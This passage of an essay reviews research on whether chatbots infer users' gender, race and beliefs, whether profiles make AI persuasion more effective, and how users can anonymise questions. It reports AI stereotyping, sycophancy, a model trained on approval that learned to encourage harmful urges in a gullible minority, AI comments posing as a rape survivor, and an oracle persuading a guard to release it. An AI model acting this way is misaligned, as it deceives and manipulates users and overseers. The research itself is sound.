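The steering experiments by Chen and colleagues are better evidence. The researchers edited the user model while the chatbots answered 120 requests, and found that this had the same effect on the answers as stating the attribute in the conversation. As they gradually raised the represented socioeconomic status, the chatbot suggested more expensive items. A word-counting classifier can't account for this, because the wording of the requests stayed the same. The chatbots evidently have an internal direction that represents something like wealth, and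 it can affect their answers. But the researchers chose the size of the edits, so the experiment doesn't show how far an ordinary question moves a chatbot in that direction.

### Testing a probe on unfamiliar clues

Training a probe on one kind of clue and testing it on another makes the test harder. Garg gives an example from research on whether models represent truth, in which probes trained on true and false comparisons of numbers were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish–English translations. A classifier trained on the wording of the number statements scored 49% on the translations, no better than chance, so the probes must have detected something more general than wording.

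Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, applied this kind of test to user models, but did not report a comparison based on words alone. They trained probes on 2,500 invented messages in which users stated their gender, race and class. Each message also mentioned someone with different attributes, such as a rich neighbour, so that the probes would learn the user's attributes and not the other person's. They read the activations at the end of the message, without adding a sentence about the user.

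They then tried the probes on messages that gave only a name or an occupation. With Magistral, a model from Mistral, the probe separated typically male from typically female first names almost perfectly (AUC .989). In the three largest of the four models they tested, the probe's gender reading for an occupation closely followed the share of women who do that job in the United States, with rank correlations between .79 and .87. The class reading followed wages less closely, with correlations between .40 and .70.

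A classifier trained only on statements such as "I'm a woman" learns nothing about nurses from them, so the models seem to represent users who say they are women and users who say they are nurses in a similar way. This suggests a representation that doesn't depend on particular words. However, the models might represent the word "nurse" as feminine without representing the user as a woman. The training messages about neighbours make this explanation less likely but can't rule it out, because "nurse" always described the user in these tests.

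High correlations across occupations show that a model leans towards whichever gender is more common in a job, as a sensible guesser would without other evidence, but not that it is right about individuals. The lean seems to come from the training text. In OLMo 2, whose training data is public, the reading for an occupation correlated at .80 with how often that text described people in the job as women.

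### When stereotypes outweigh what the user said

When users state their gender, a model should have little room to guess. To test this, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, needed conversations that kept users' statements about themselves separate from their tastes. They point out that the role-played users in the earlier conversations mostly revealed themselves through stereotypes, so nobody could isolate the effect of stereotypes.

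They therefore built 14,000 conversations from templates. The simulated user opened by stating their age, gender, race or class, or by giving none of these details, and then asked for advice over six rounds about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some users liked things with no particular associations, such as bread or watching films, and others liked things that people associate with one group, such as miso soup or beer. The replies came from three open models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. The researchers trained their probes only on the opening messages and included "no information" among the possible answers.

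When users had said nothing about their background but had stereotypically Asian tastes, the probe for Gemma classified them as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when their tastes were neutral. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

Stereotypes had less influence when users stated an attribute, but sometimes still outweighed the statement. Llama's probe misclassified users' gender up to 38.6% of the time when their interests were stereotypical of a different gender. When users who had said they were white discussed topics associated with another race, Gemma's probe classified them as that race more often than as white.

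A reader could make this mistake by treating related clues as independent. Suppose a user's statement that he is a man makes it 200 times as likely that he is a man as a woman. He then mentions six interests, each three times as common among women. If the reader treats the interests as independent, they multiply to a ratio of 729, which outweighs the statement and leaves odds of about 3.6 to 1 that he is a woman. But interests tend to occur together, as habits of phrasing do, so six related ones are much weaker evidence than 729 to 1. The models may go wrong for some other reason, but a long conversation gives any reader that ignores this dependence more chances to override a plain statement.

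The probe readings need some caution. During neutral conversations, the probes began to indicate that Llama and Gemma represented the user as a child, although nothing in the text suggested this. Probes trained on opening messages may therefore become unreliable later in a conversation. Comparing stereotyped with neutral conversations removes any error common to both, but a mention of miso soup might activate a general representation of Asia without changing what the model represents about the user. The researchers also read the activations after inserting "I think the race of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute, so they did prompt the models to consider that attribute.

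The models' answers provide a separate check. After a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, the user asked Llama for a story about themselves at a festival "from my culture", and it described Korean street food and K-pop. Llama might have continued the theme of the earlier messages without inferring anything about the user. Gemma's answers about gender are harder to explain that way. When users stated one gender and then discussed interests stereotypically associated with another, the share of relevant answers that mentioned the gender associated with those interests rose by 8 to 26 percentage points.

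### Beliefs that show in the answers

A probe trained to predict a user's true gender has the wrong target if the model represents that gender incorrectly. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research lab Transluce, therefore compares activations with what it calls revealed beliefs, the assumptions about the user implied by a model's answers. For example, if someone asks where to renew their driving licence and the model directs them to an office in Tokyo, its revealed belief is that they live in Japan.

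To measure a revealed belief, the researchers add a follow-up request to a conversation and generate several answers. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, then chooses which value of the attribute each answer assumes, with "none of the above" as an option. They repeat this step with the options in different orders and average the probabilities.

The researchers then train a decoder, a second language model that answers questions about the activations of the first. The method comes from Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024). In the Transluce version, the decoder starts as a copy of the model under study. Its input is a row of placeholder question marks followed by a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" The researchers replace the decoder's activations at the question marks with activations from the original conversation, and train it to give answers that match the original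 model's behaviour. Unlike a probe, which needs separate training for each attribute, a decoder can answer questions about attributes that were not in its training data.

The training examples pair an instruction that describes the user with a question whose answer should depend on the description. In one, the instruction mentions that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day. The decoder gets only the activations from the user's question, which doesn't mention exercise, so it can learn the right answer only if the model carries that information forward from the instruction.

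Models often did not act on such information. Of about 399,000 examples prepared for the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models, only 79,000, or 20%, passed a check that the model's answer reflected the attribute. Some of the others were poor examples. Still, the instruction had revealed the attribute and the researchers had designed the question to depend on it, so the low pass rate suggests that a model may not use all the information it has.

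The most relevant test used PRISM, a collection of real chatbot conversations whose users had also completed a survey about themselves. The decoder identified the user's gender correctly 61% of the time, while asking the model directly gave the correct answer 56% of the time. The decoder's answer matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, and it predicted that belief better than a probe trained on users' true gender. These results would be expected if the decoder reads what the model assumes about the user and the model is often mistaken.

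Measuring the belief was difficult. The researchers asked for an imaginary encyclopedia entry and obituary of the user, and kept only conversations where both implied the same gender. These conversations probably had the clearest clues, so the decoder might score below 61% on the full set. A third request, for a story about the user, almost always produced a female character. The researchers found no requests neutral enough to use for other attributes, or for the larger Llama model.

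It is hard to write an obituary without choosing between "he" and "she", so the model might pick a gender only when it starts to write. The decoder's 73% counts against this, because the decoder read activations from the user's last message, before the request for an obituary. But Choi and colleagues compared the decoder with probes and direct questions, not with a classifier given only the words. Garg's results suggest that such a classifier might also have predicted the obituary's pronouns.

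Identifying a user's attributes from a language model's activations doesn't show that the model uses that information in its answers. Researchers tested this with two decoders, one that read a single middle layer of the model and one that read every layer. The two were about equally good at identifying attributes. When the researchers adjusted the activations until the single-layer decoder reported a different attribute, the model's answers changed much less than the decoder's report. When they did the same with the decoder that read every layer, the answers usually changed to match the new attribute.

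The researchers also traced which of the model's internal units, or neurons, influenced its answers about a user's country. Strengthening 14 neurons linked to France made the model more likely to name France. The decoder's reports changed too, although the decoder had never been trained on such edits. This is good evidence that the model can use a representation of the user's country. However, the users in this test were invented characters whose descriptions contained obvious national stereotypes.

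### Why one figure is 61% and another 89.5%

Chen and colleagues also tested their gender probes on Reddit comments by real people who had reported their gender. Without further training, the probes were right 89.5% of the time. That is much higher than the decoder's 61%, but it doesn't by itself show that probes work better or that chatbots can usually infer their users' gender.

As in the author-profiling studies, the kind of text probably matters more than the method. In one PRISM conversation, a man asks how to earn extra money to reduce his credit card debt and how to stop spending when he lacks the willpower. A woman could have written either message. By contrast, Reddit comments often describe the writer's partner, body or childhood.

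Some people may also have stated their gender in the comments that the probe read, in which case it only had to recognise the statement. The poster that reports the result doesn't mention removing such statements. It also doesn't give the proportions of men and women, so the baseline is unknown.

Both figures depend on how much the texts reveal, so neither measures how strongly a model represents gender in general. An oracle's questions are more like the texts in PRISM than those from Reddit. The 61% is modestly better than the 50% expected from a coin toss if half the users were men and half were women. A model may also form a confident but mistaken belief from a text that reveals very little, and neither score would distinguish that from having no belief.

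### Asking the model what it thinks

Asking a system what it has inferred about a user is a poor way to find out. In the conversations that Neplenbroek and colleagues built, users who hadn't stated their background sometimes ended by asking "What is my race?" or a similar question. The models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of their answers, however stereotyped the conversation had been. This was true even of Gemma, though its probe had classified nearly every user with Asian tastes as Asian.

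Choi and colleagues found a wider gap between the decoder and direct questions in the larger Llama model. On PRISM, the decoder matched the user's actual gender 47% of the time, compared with 26% for an open question and 6% for a multiple-choice one. They suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable, but two models from one family are weak evidence for a trend. Randomly guessing "man" or "woman" would also have been more accurate than all three methods. The low scores for direct questions may reflect refusals to guess a user's gender more than the lack of an internal representation of it.

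Newer decoders may recover more. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) reports that a decoder fine-tuned on the Transluce questions and answers identifies user attributes accurately and reveals information that models fail to report about themselves, such as when they have relied on a hint. But reading activations requires access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Without that access, outsiders can only change a detail about the user and see whether the answers change.

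In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's tests of GPT-5, when users asked for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", the model declined over 98% of the time and asked for more context. The researchers then put users' favourite sports in its instructions, as if saved from an earlier conversation, and had it choose between a typically male and a typically female job. It recommended the typically male job in 82.7% of cases when the sports were typically male, and in 62.5% when they were typically female.

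GPT-5 may have inferred a gender from the sports, but it could also have reasoned that someone who likes rugby would enjoy physical work. The researchers could not check its activations. A test with names mostly avoids this ambiguity, because a name has no direct bearing on which sport someone would enjoy. GPT-OSS suggested dance, hip-hop and Zumba about twice as often to users with female-sounding names, and powerlifting and jiu-jitsu more than twice as often to users with male-sounding ones. This difference is hard to explain unless the model associated the names with a gender and that association affected its suggestions.

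## Whether a profile makes influence more effective

GPT-OSS tailored its answers by suggesting dance more often to users with female-sounding names, but the test didn't show whether this made anyone more likely to take up dancing. A profile increases a system's influence only if the system infers something true about the reader and uses it to choose a message that changes the reader's mind more than an untailored one would.

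In most experiments, researchers collect the profile with a questionnaire and give it to the model, so the results show how well tailoring works when the profile is accurate. Tailoring should usually work less well when a system has to infer the profile from someone's questions, and we can estimate the difference.

### What a wrong guess costs

Suppose a system has two versions of a message, one for extraverts and one for introverts. Let z be a person's extraversion, measured in standard deviations from the average. The extravert version moves that person's opinion by a + bz points, and the introvert version moves it by a − bz. Sending everyone the same version gives an average effect of a. If the system had every person's z, it would send each person the more effective version and raise the average effect by b·E|z|, where E|z| is people's average distance from the mean.

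Now suppose the system has only an estimate x, also in standard deviations, which correlates with z at r. If both are normally distributed, people with a given estimate have an average true score of rx. A system that picks the version by the sign of x therefore gains b·r·|x| on average from those people. Since |x| and |z| have the same average, the gain over everybody is

expected gain = r × (gain from perfect knowledge)

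If perfect knowledge were worth 4 points, GPT-4's ratings would be worth about 0.5 points for people who had talked to a plain assistant (r = .117) and about 1.8 points for people whom a chatbot had encouraged to talk about themselves (r = .443). The system would send the wrong version to 46% of the first group and 35% of the second.

A system can also write one generic message for everyone. If that message is c points better on average than the two tailored versions, tailoring is more effective only when r is greater than c divided by the gain from perfect knowledge. With a 4-point gain and a generic message that is 1 point better, r has to exceed .25. It would if the system drew people out, but not if it only read their ordinary requests.

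The derivation assumes that the estimate matters only because it tracks the trait. But a question can reveal something more useful than a trait, such as the particular doubt that stops someone from agreeing, and the formula doesn't account for that.

### Ads that match a personality

The best-known early experiment used inferred profiles. In 2017 the psychologist Sandra Matz and colleagues ran Facebook advertising campaigns that reached about 3.5 million people. They targeted users whose "likes" tend to go with high or low extraversion or openness. Ads that matched the inferred trait brought in up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or untailored ones.

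The larger figure comes from a beauty retailer's campaign in which about 3.1 million people made 390 purchases, or one for every 8,000 people. Critics also pointed out that Facebook's software partly determined who saw each ad. It prioritises people who seem likely to respond, so the groups may have differed in more than the ad they saw.

Language models made it easy to write different versions of a message for different personalities. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues had GPT-3 write iPhone ads for people high or low in four of the Big Five traits. Participants saw the two ads for each trait side by side and rated which was more effective. The researchers measured participants' personalities with a questionnaire rather than inferring them.

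In the larger of the two iPhone studies, with 471 people, each additional standard deviation of extraversion went with a preference .29 standard deviations stronger for the ad aimed at extraverts. The corresponding figures were .20 for conscientiousness and .16 for openness, while agreeableness had no effect. Telling participants that an AI had written the ads, or even that it had aimed them at particular personalities, made no significant difference.

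If a system had to infer extraversion, we would multiply the .29 by r, which gives about .13 at r = .443 and .03 at r = .117. The comparison also favors tailoring, because the matching ad was compared with one that GPT-3 had written for the opposite kind of person. A good ad written for everybody might have been more effective than either.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reported that political ads were more persuasive when matched to people's personalities. But people's ratings of a message don't always predict its effect on them. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments on charitable giving in which changing a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy but didn't consistently affect their donations.

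### Debates and political messages

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate American political and social questions online for about ten minutes, against either GPT-4 or another person. The researchers assigned the topics and sides, and measured participants' opinions before and after the debate. Half the opponents also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, taken from a survey the participant had filled in.

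When GPT-4 had the profile, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than with human debaters who had no profile (95% interval 26% to 161%). Without the profile, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher than those human debaters', which could easily be chance. The ratio of the two (1.81/1.22) suggests that the profile raised GPT-4's odds by about half.

This is some of the strongest evidence for tailoring, but it rests on two groups of 150 debates, and the difference between them was barely statistically significant (P = .04). The true effect could be much smaller. GPT-4 was also told to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and a debater with so little room has more to gain from knowing which argument to use.

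Human debaters who received the same profiles did no better than those who didn't. Their estimated odds of persuading their opponents were 16% lower, though this too could be due to chance. Accurate information about a person evidently doesn't help a persuader who can't use it to make a better argument.

A larger experiment found that GPT-4 sometimes had the same difficulty. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 up to nine facts each participant had reported, such as age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote a message of about 200 words on one of four political issues. Other participants read a generic message or one that GPT-4 had tailored to a false profile. The final sample of 8,587 people included a control group that read nothing.

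| Message | Average shift in opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Generic | 6.20 |
| Tailored to the reader's real profile | 4.83 |
| Tailored to a false profile | 3.12 |

Only the gap between the generic and the falsely tailored messages was statistically significant. More facts didn't clearly help either, since each one added an estimated 0.13 points, which is consistent with no effect.

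On support for NATO, messages tailored to a person's real profile moved opinion by 5.6 points, compared with 1.0 for messages tailored to a false one. The generic message moved opinion more than either, by 8.4 points. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what people in a given group believe, or stereotyped them. They also consider the possibility that the best case for a policy is much the same for everyone.

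Inference would add its own errors to these. If a system guessed the whole profile correctly for two-thirds of its readers and got everything wrong for the rest, its tailored messages would shift opinion by about 4.3 points on average, less than if it sent everyone the generic message.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested appeals for donations in two studies. Correctly tailored messages raised more money than generic ones in only one of the studies. Falsely tailored messages did worse than generic ones in both, perhaps because readers noticed that the appeal seemed meant for someone else.

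*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) argues that researchers should ask which kind of tailoring works and by how much, rather than whether tailoring can help, because a persuader with a profile can do everything that one without it can, and more. This reasoning holds for an ideal persuader, which would ignore the profile whenever it didn't help. But GPT-4, when told to use the profile, wrote messages that were significantly less persuasive than its generic ones on two of the four issues.

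The null results do not prove that better tailoring would fail. Hackenburg and Margetts make this point themselves in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), and their original paper treats its result as a lower bound on what models might achieve. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that the findings conflict partly because researchers tailor messages differently, some using a person's existing opinion and others only their demographics. There was also little evidence for a long time. Only one study reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) had explicitly built tailoring into a model's messages.

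### Tailoring against information and better models

The most precise estimate comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Most of the 76,977 British adults in its three experiments talked with one of 19 language models that tried to change their mind on a political issue. The researchers randomly varied whether the model had a profile of the person. In the first experiment, the profile contained the person's starting opinion and their written reasons for it. Later profiles added nine items, including age, education, party and how confident the person was.

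They also used the profile in more than one way. The simplest was to put it in the model's instructions. A more elaborate method used a second model, trained on earlier conversations, to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. No method in any of the experiments added more than one percentage point.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model a profile (average over all methods) | 0.43 |
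| Training with ten times the computing power | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Holding a conversation with GPT-4o, instead of reading one message from it | 2.94 |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |

These figures come from separate comparisons, so they don't simply add up. The effect of a profile is real (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) but small beside the average total effect of 9.4 points. Models that made more factual claims tended to persuade people more, and this accounted for about 44% of the variation between the experimental conditions. The claims didn't have to be true to persuade. The same GPT-4o from March 2025 was accurate in 62% of its claims when told to use facts and evidence, and in 78% without that instruction.

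But the 0.43 points don't measure everything a model gains from information about its reader. Every participant typed replies, and the models without a profile had those replies too. Someone who opposes a new tax because their shop is struggling will probably say so. The experiment therefore shows how little a profile adds once a person has started talking, but it can't show how much the models gained by adapting to what the person said.

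Information also seems to explain why AI systems are now more persuasive than experts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared frontier models with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions. In the experiments on political opinions, every model had the same instruction to provide information, whoever the reader was. The models moved opinion by about 14 points, while the debaters moved it by 8.3.

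The advantage over the debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the models to human speed and length. The models then made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better or worse than debaters who had trained against them. Human persuaders who said they relied on things like stories, careful listening or the other person's values were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

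Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations for why making many claims helps, one of which is that a longer list is more likely to include an argument that a given person finds convincing. If each claim had an independent 10% chance of being convincing, 12 claims would include at least one convincing argument 72% of the time, and 37 claims would do so 98% of the time. If this explanation is right, a profile should matter most when answers have to be short, because a system that can include many arguments has less need to predict which one will work.

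The same experiments give a hint about which facts about a reader matter. Only two of the 14 reader characteristics tested changed the size of the AI's advantage over humans. They were how much the person already agreed and how much they knew about the issue. The effect of prior agreement may partly reflect that people who already agree have less room to be persuaded further. Questions tend to reveal both characteristics more readily than they reveal personality.

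### The withdrawn experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on ChangeMyView, the Reddit debating forum. For some of the comments, a language model first inferred the original poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their Reddit history, and the comment drew on that profile. The experiment is one of the few on persuasion to infer profiles from people's writing, as an oracle would have to.

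According to the researchers' draft, the tailored comments changed the poster's mind 18% of the time, the generic ones 17%, and those by human commenters about 3%. The 95% intervals for the first two figures extended roughly four points in each direction, so tailoring might have raised the rate by several points or lowered it somewhat.

The forum's members had not agreed to take part, and its rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. In some comments, the AI posed as an invented person, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. They said the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without first consulting the university's ethics commission. After an outcry, the researchers decided not to publish.

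No journal reviewed the draft, and nobody checked whether the inferred attributes were right. The comparison with human commenters was not randomised, and it was also unfair, because a comment from a supposed trauma counsellor may persuade through its false credentials. The comparison between tailored and generic comments is less affected by these problems, and it showed almost no difference.

### Agreeing with an unstated belief

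A system can tailor its answers without anyone drawing up a profile or asking it to persuade. Many chatbots are prone to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. If a system has inferred what someone believes, it can agree with them before they state an opinion.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with 38 American students, who used a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks and sent it an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then had GPT 4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 describe one possible government policy on each of ten subjects, such as immigration and taxes, both with and without the student's conversations as context. The students rated how closely each answer matched their own politics on a four-point scale, without knowing which answers were based on their conversations.

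On average, the conversations made no significant difference to the answers. The answers moved towards a student's politics only when the model could infer them, and then by roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points. Students judged GPT 4.1 Mini's description of their views at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude's in 45%. How much a student's chats revealed was not randomly assigned, so students whose politics showed may have differed from the rest in other ways.

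The researchers also tested for flattery by giving five models personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts whose writers, according to other users, had behaved badly. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had no context, 30% of its answers did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Adding a summary of the student's earlier conversations and an instruction to personalise raised this share by about 45 percentage points. Adding the conversations themselves raised it by only 12 points, so the summary or the instruction probably caused most of the larger increase.

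Other models responded differently. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable even after conversations that contained nothing about the user, so an increase in agreeableness does not always mean that a model has inferred what the user wants to hear.

The study measured the answers but not their effect on the students. Agreeing with people might make them surer of a view they already hold, or make them trust the system more on other subjects. Leung and Urminsky's experiments give some support to the first possibility, because people who read ChatGPT's answers to a slanted query often moved toward the slant. A system that agrees with its readers in this way could strengthen a mistaken belief without having any aim of its own.

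### Training on approval

A system could also learn to treat susceptible people differently because its training rewards this. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

In one simulation, users told a therapy chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs. Most users rated the chatbot well when it gave sound advice, but a minority, whom the researchers called "gameable", rated it well when it encouraged the urge. The chatbot learned to encourage the gameable users and give everyone else proper advice, even when only 2% of users were gameable. The researchers had not instructed it to manipulate anyone or build a profile.

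The reward explains why. Suppose a model gains one point for encouraging a gameable user and loses one for encouraging anyone else. If 2% of users are gameable, encouraging everybody loses an average of 0.96 points per user, while encouraging only the gameable ones gains 0.02. A model that has to guess who is gameable faces the same trade-off between correct and false flags as a system that looks for distress. It gains points only if more than half of its flags are correct, so it would lose points with the hypothetical detector described earlier, which had 14% of its flags correct. If each false flag lost only a tenth of a point, the model would gain points with the same detector.

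In the simulation, users were easy to flag correctly. The researchers had another model write each user's background and told it to imply that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others could make their own decisions. The targeting also emerged when the backgrounds didn't describe gameable users as gullible, so the model could learn from other cues. But those cues still differed consistently between the two groups, and the evidence that real people's writing reveals their gullibility is poor.

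The experiment shows that training a model on approval can be enough to make it treat a small group of users badly, and that ordinary tests may miss this. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained models scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. If developers train an oracle on its readers' satisfaction, it could learn to do the same. The experiment had no real users, so it doesn't show that anyone would give in.

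### When only one reader matters

An oracle may need to persuade only one person, and an average over thousands could hide a large effect on a few. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a profile added 0.43 points on average. That average would be the same if tailoring had moved everyone by 0.43 points, or if it had moved one person in 100 by 43 points and the rest not at all. The two cases are nearly equivalent for an election, but the second is far more alarming if a single guard can let the oracle out.

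But to take advantage of that, the system would have to identify its reader as the one in 100. If nothing sets the reader apart, the best forecast for that person is still the average. Researchers have had little success finding groups that respond especially strongly to tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts found no significant differences by gender, education, religion or party, though people aged 46 or over responded more to tailored messages than younger people did. A wrong guess also carries the risk described earlier, that an oracle's reader will notice it and shut the system down.

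The argument from averages is stronger when the system has many chances. If each answer had an independent 1% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 answers succeeded. Real attempts are not independent, since someone who resists an argument once will probably resist a similar one later. Still, a system that records which answers its reader accepted could improve over time. The political experiments gave models a few survey answers and a conversation of about ten minutes with a stranger. None of them tested a system with a year of one person's questions, so their averages can't rule out a larger effect in that case.

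For now, the measured danger to a single reader comes mostly from persuasion that would work on almost anyone. The models that beat the debaters shifted opinion by 14 points without a profile. Among the people whom the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but it could still influence a decision that the reader makes within an afternoon.

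## Ways to limit what questions give away

People who don't want an oracle to profile them can change the text they send or the channel that carries it. Designers can change the oracle itself or what it is rewarded for. Only changes to the text or channel reduce the information that reaches the oracle, which limits what it could infer, however capable it is.

### Rewriting by hand

The simplest measure is to reread a question and take out whatever gives too much away. *Beyond PII* tested how well 240 American adults could do this. Each read four short, invented online comments. From each comment, a language model could infer one attribute of the writer, such as age or occupation. Participants rated how likely the model was to infer each of eight attributes. They recognised the right one 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best with location (67%) and worst with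 occupation (21%).

The researchers then revealed the attribute and asked participants to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer it. Only 27.6% of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT, given the same information, succeeded 50% of the time. Rescriber, a tool that finds personal details in prompts, succeeded 24% of the time when it replaced them with placeholders and 12% when it used vaguer words. Both Rescriber figures exclude the 22% of comments in which it found nothing to change. This was a hard test for Rescriber, which is designed to remove explicit details, and the figures for both tools are rough because they come from only 32 comments. People would probably do worse than 27.6% in ordinary use, when nobody tells them what to hide.

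Many rewrites failed because they reworded a clue without removing it. In one comment, the writer said they got more respect from people for "driving them around", which suggested a taxi driver. A participant changed this to giving people rides, but the model still inferred the occupation. ChatGPT made a similar mistake with a comment about the ghost in Munich's Residenz. It wrote "a famous palace" but kept the mentions of the executed monarch and the ornate halls, which were enough to identify Munich.

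Paraphrasing was the most common strategy and the least successful. It worked 37% of the time, compared with 67% for replacing a detail with something more general and 71% for adding ambiguity. These figures are too high because they come from 124 rewrites that the researchers chose to include similar numbers of successes and failures. If half were successes, adjusting to the true success rate of 27.6% gives about 18% for paraphrasing, 43% for generalising and 49% for ambiguity. The ambiguity figure is based on just 14 rewrites.

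### Automatic anonymisers

Software can test each rewrite before anyone sends it. In *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) used one language model to guess a writer's attributes and explain which clues it used. A second model edited those clues, and the two repeated the process on the new text. The researchers tried this on 426 Reddit profiles.

| Version of the text | Attributes GPT-4 inferred correctly |
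|---|---|
| Original | 86.7% |
| After a commercial masking tool | 66.3% |
| After three rounds of guessing and editing | 45.3% |
| After five rounds | 41.6% |

After three rounds of anonymisation, GPT-4 named the right city only 1.3% of the time, but it named the right country 46% of the time. The subject of a text can also be enough to reveal something about the writer. If someone discusses which shade of lipstick to wear, a model will probably guess that the writer is a woman, even after an anonymiser has removed every direct reference to the writer's sex. The guess relies on the base rate of women among people who discuss lipstick, so the only way to prevent it is to change the subject.

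An anonymiser that runs on a company's servers has to receive the original text, so it hides nothing from the company if the company also runs the oracle. For *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) therefore trained a small model that runs on the user's own computer. On 500 texts with clues that depended on context, it reduced a strong reader's accuracy from 78% to 33%. But its rewrites scored only 0.36 out of 1 for preserving the original meaning, as judged by another model. An anonymiser that used Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.68 for meaning but left the reader's accuracy at 45%. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) also warns that this kind of anonymiser can ruin the text when it runs on a small local model.

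Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh also found that when they penalised the anonymiser during training only if a practice reader guessed correctly, it learned to leave the clue in place and reword it just enough to mislead that reader. A stronger reader could still recover many of the clues. Penalising every confident guess, right or wrong, made the anonymiser delete the clues instead. People can test anonymised text only against the readers available to them, and an answering system might be better at recovering clues than any of those.

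### Why hiding style leaves content

In 2012 Michael Brennan, Sadia Afroz and Rachel Greenstadt published a test of whether people can disguise their writing style. Untrained volunteers wrote one passage trying to hide their style and another imitating the novelist Cormac McCarthy. The stylometric programs of the time did about as well as random guessing at naming the writer, or worse. Machine-translating a text into another language and back was much less effective at hiding the writer's identity.

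Those programs relied on style, so disguising it was enough to defeat them. A language model can also use what the text is about. If X is an attribute of the writer, C the content of the text and S its style, the information that the text contains about X is

I(X; C, S) = I(X; C) + I(X; S | C)

The second term is what style adds for a reader who already knows the content. Disguising style can remove only that term, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the content and therefore the first term.

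What people write seems to reveal much more about their personal attributes than how they word it. In *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Dipper, a paraphrasing model, on Reddit-style texts. It lowered a reader's accuracy at inferring these attributes only from 65.0% to 61.4%. Identifying a writer by name can depend more on style, as it seemed to when Desai and colleagues had a model reword anonymous peer reviews.

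### Random rewriting with a guarantee

*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) describes deleting or masking words as surface-level protection, and lists differential privacy among the other common approaches. This method rewrites text partly at random and limits how much any reader can learn from the result. For every pair of original texts x and x′, and every possible rewrite y, it requires

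P(y | x) ≤ e^ε × P(y | x′)

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. No rewrite can be more than e^ε times as likely from one original as from another, so seeing one rewritten question can't multiply the odds of any guess about the writer by more than e^ε. If ε is 1, the limit is about 2.7. A system that starts with a 30% estimate that someone believes nuclear power is dangerous could raise it to at most 54% after one question, however good the system is at inference.

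The limits multiply over a series of questions, so after ten the ratio could be as high as e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is too high to offer much protection.

This condition makes the rewrites much less useful because it applies to every pair of texts. A question about freezing rice and one about chemotherapy would have to be almost equally likely to produce any given rewrite, so the oracle could hardly tell which one the person had asked. Practical versions use a larger ε or give the full guarantee only for similar texts, which makes the rewrites more useful but weakens the guarantee.

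### One question, rewritten four ways

Suppose a parent types the question in the first row of this table. The other rows show four ways to rewrite it.

| Version | Wording | Clues that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Original | My daughter's in the Royal Children's on prednisolone and I'm back on nights Thursday. Can she still get her 4 year old needles next week or do we wait whilst she's on it? | All |
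| Masked | My daughter's in [PLACE] on prednisolone and I'm back on nights [DATE]. Can she still get her [AGE] needles [DATE] or do we wait whilst she's on it? | Has a daughter in treatment, works nights, says "needles" and "whilst" |
| Paraphrased | My little girl is on prednisolone at the Royal Children's, and my night shifts restart on Thursday. Should her four-year-old vaccinations go ahead next week or wait until the treatment ends? | All except "needles" and "whilst" |
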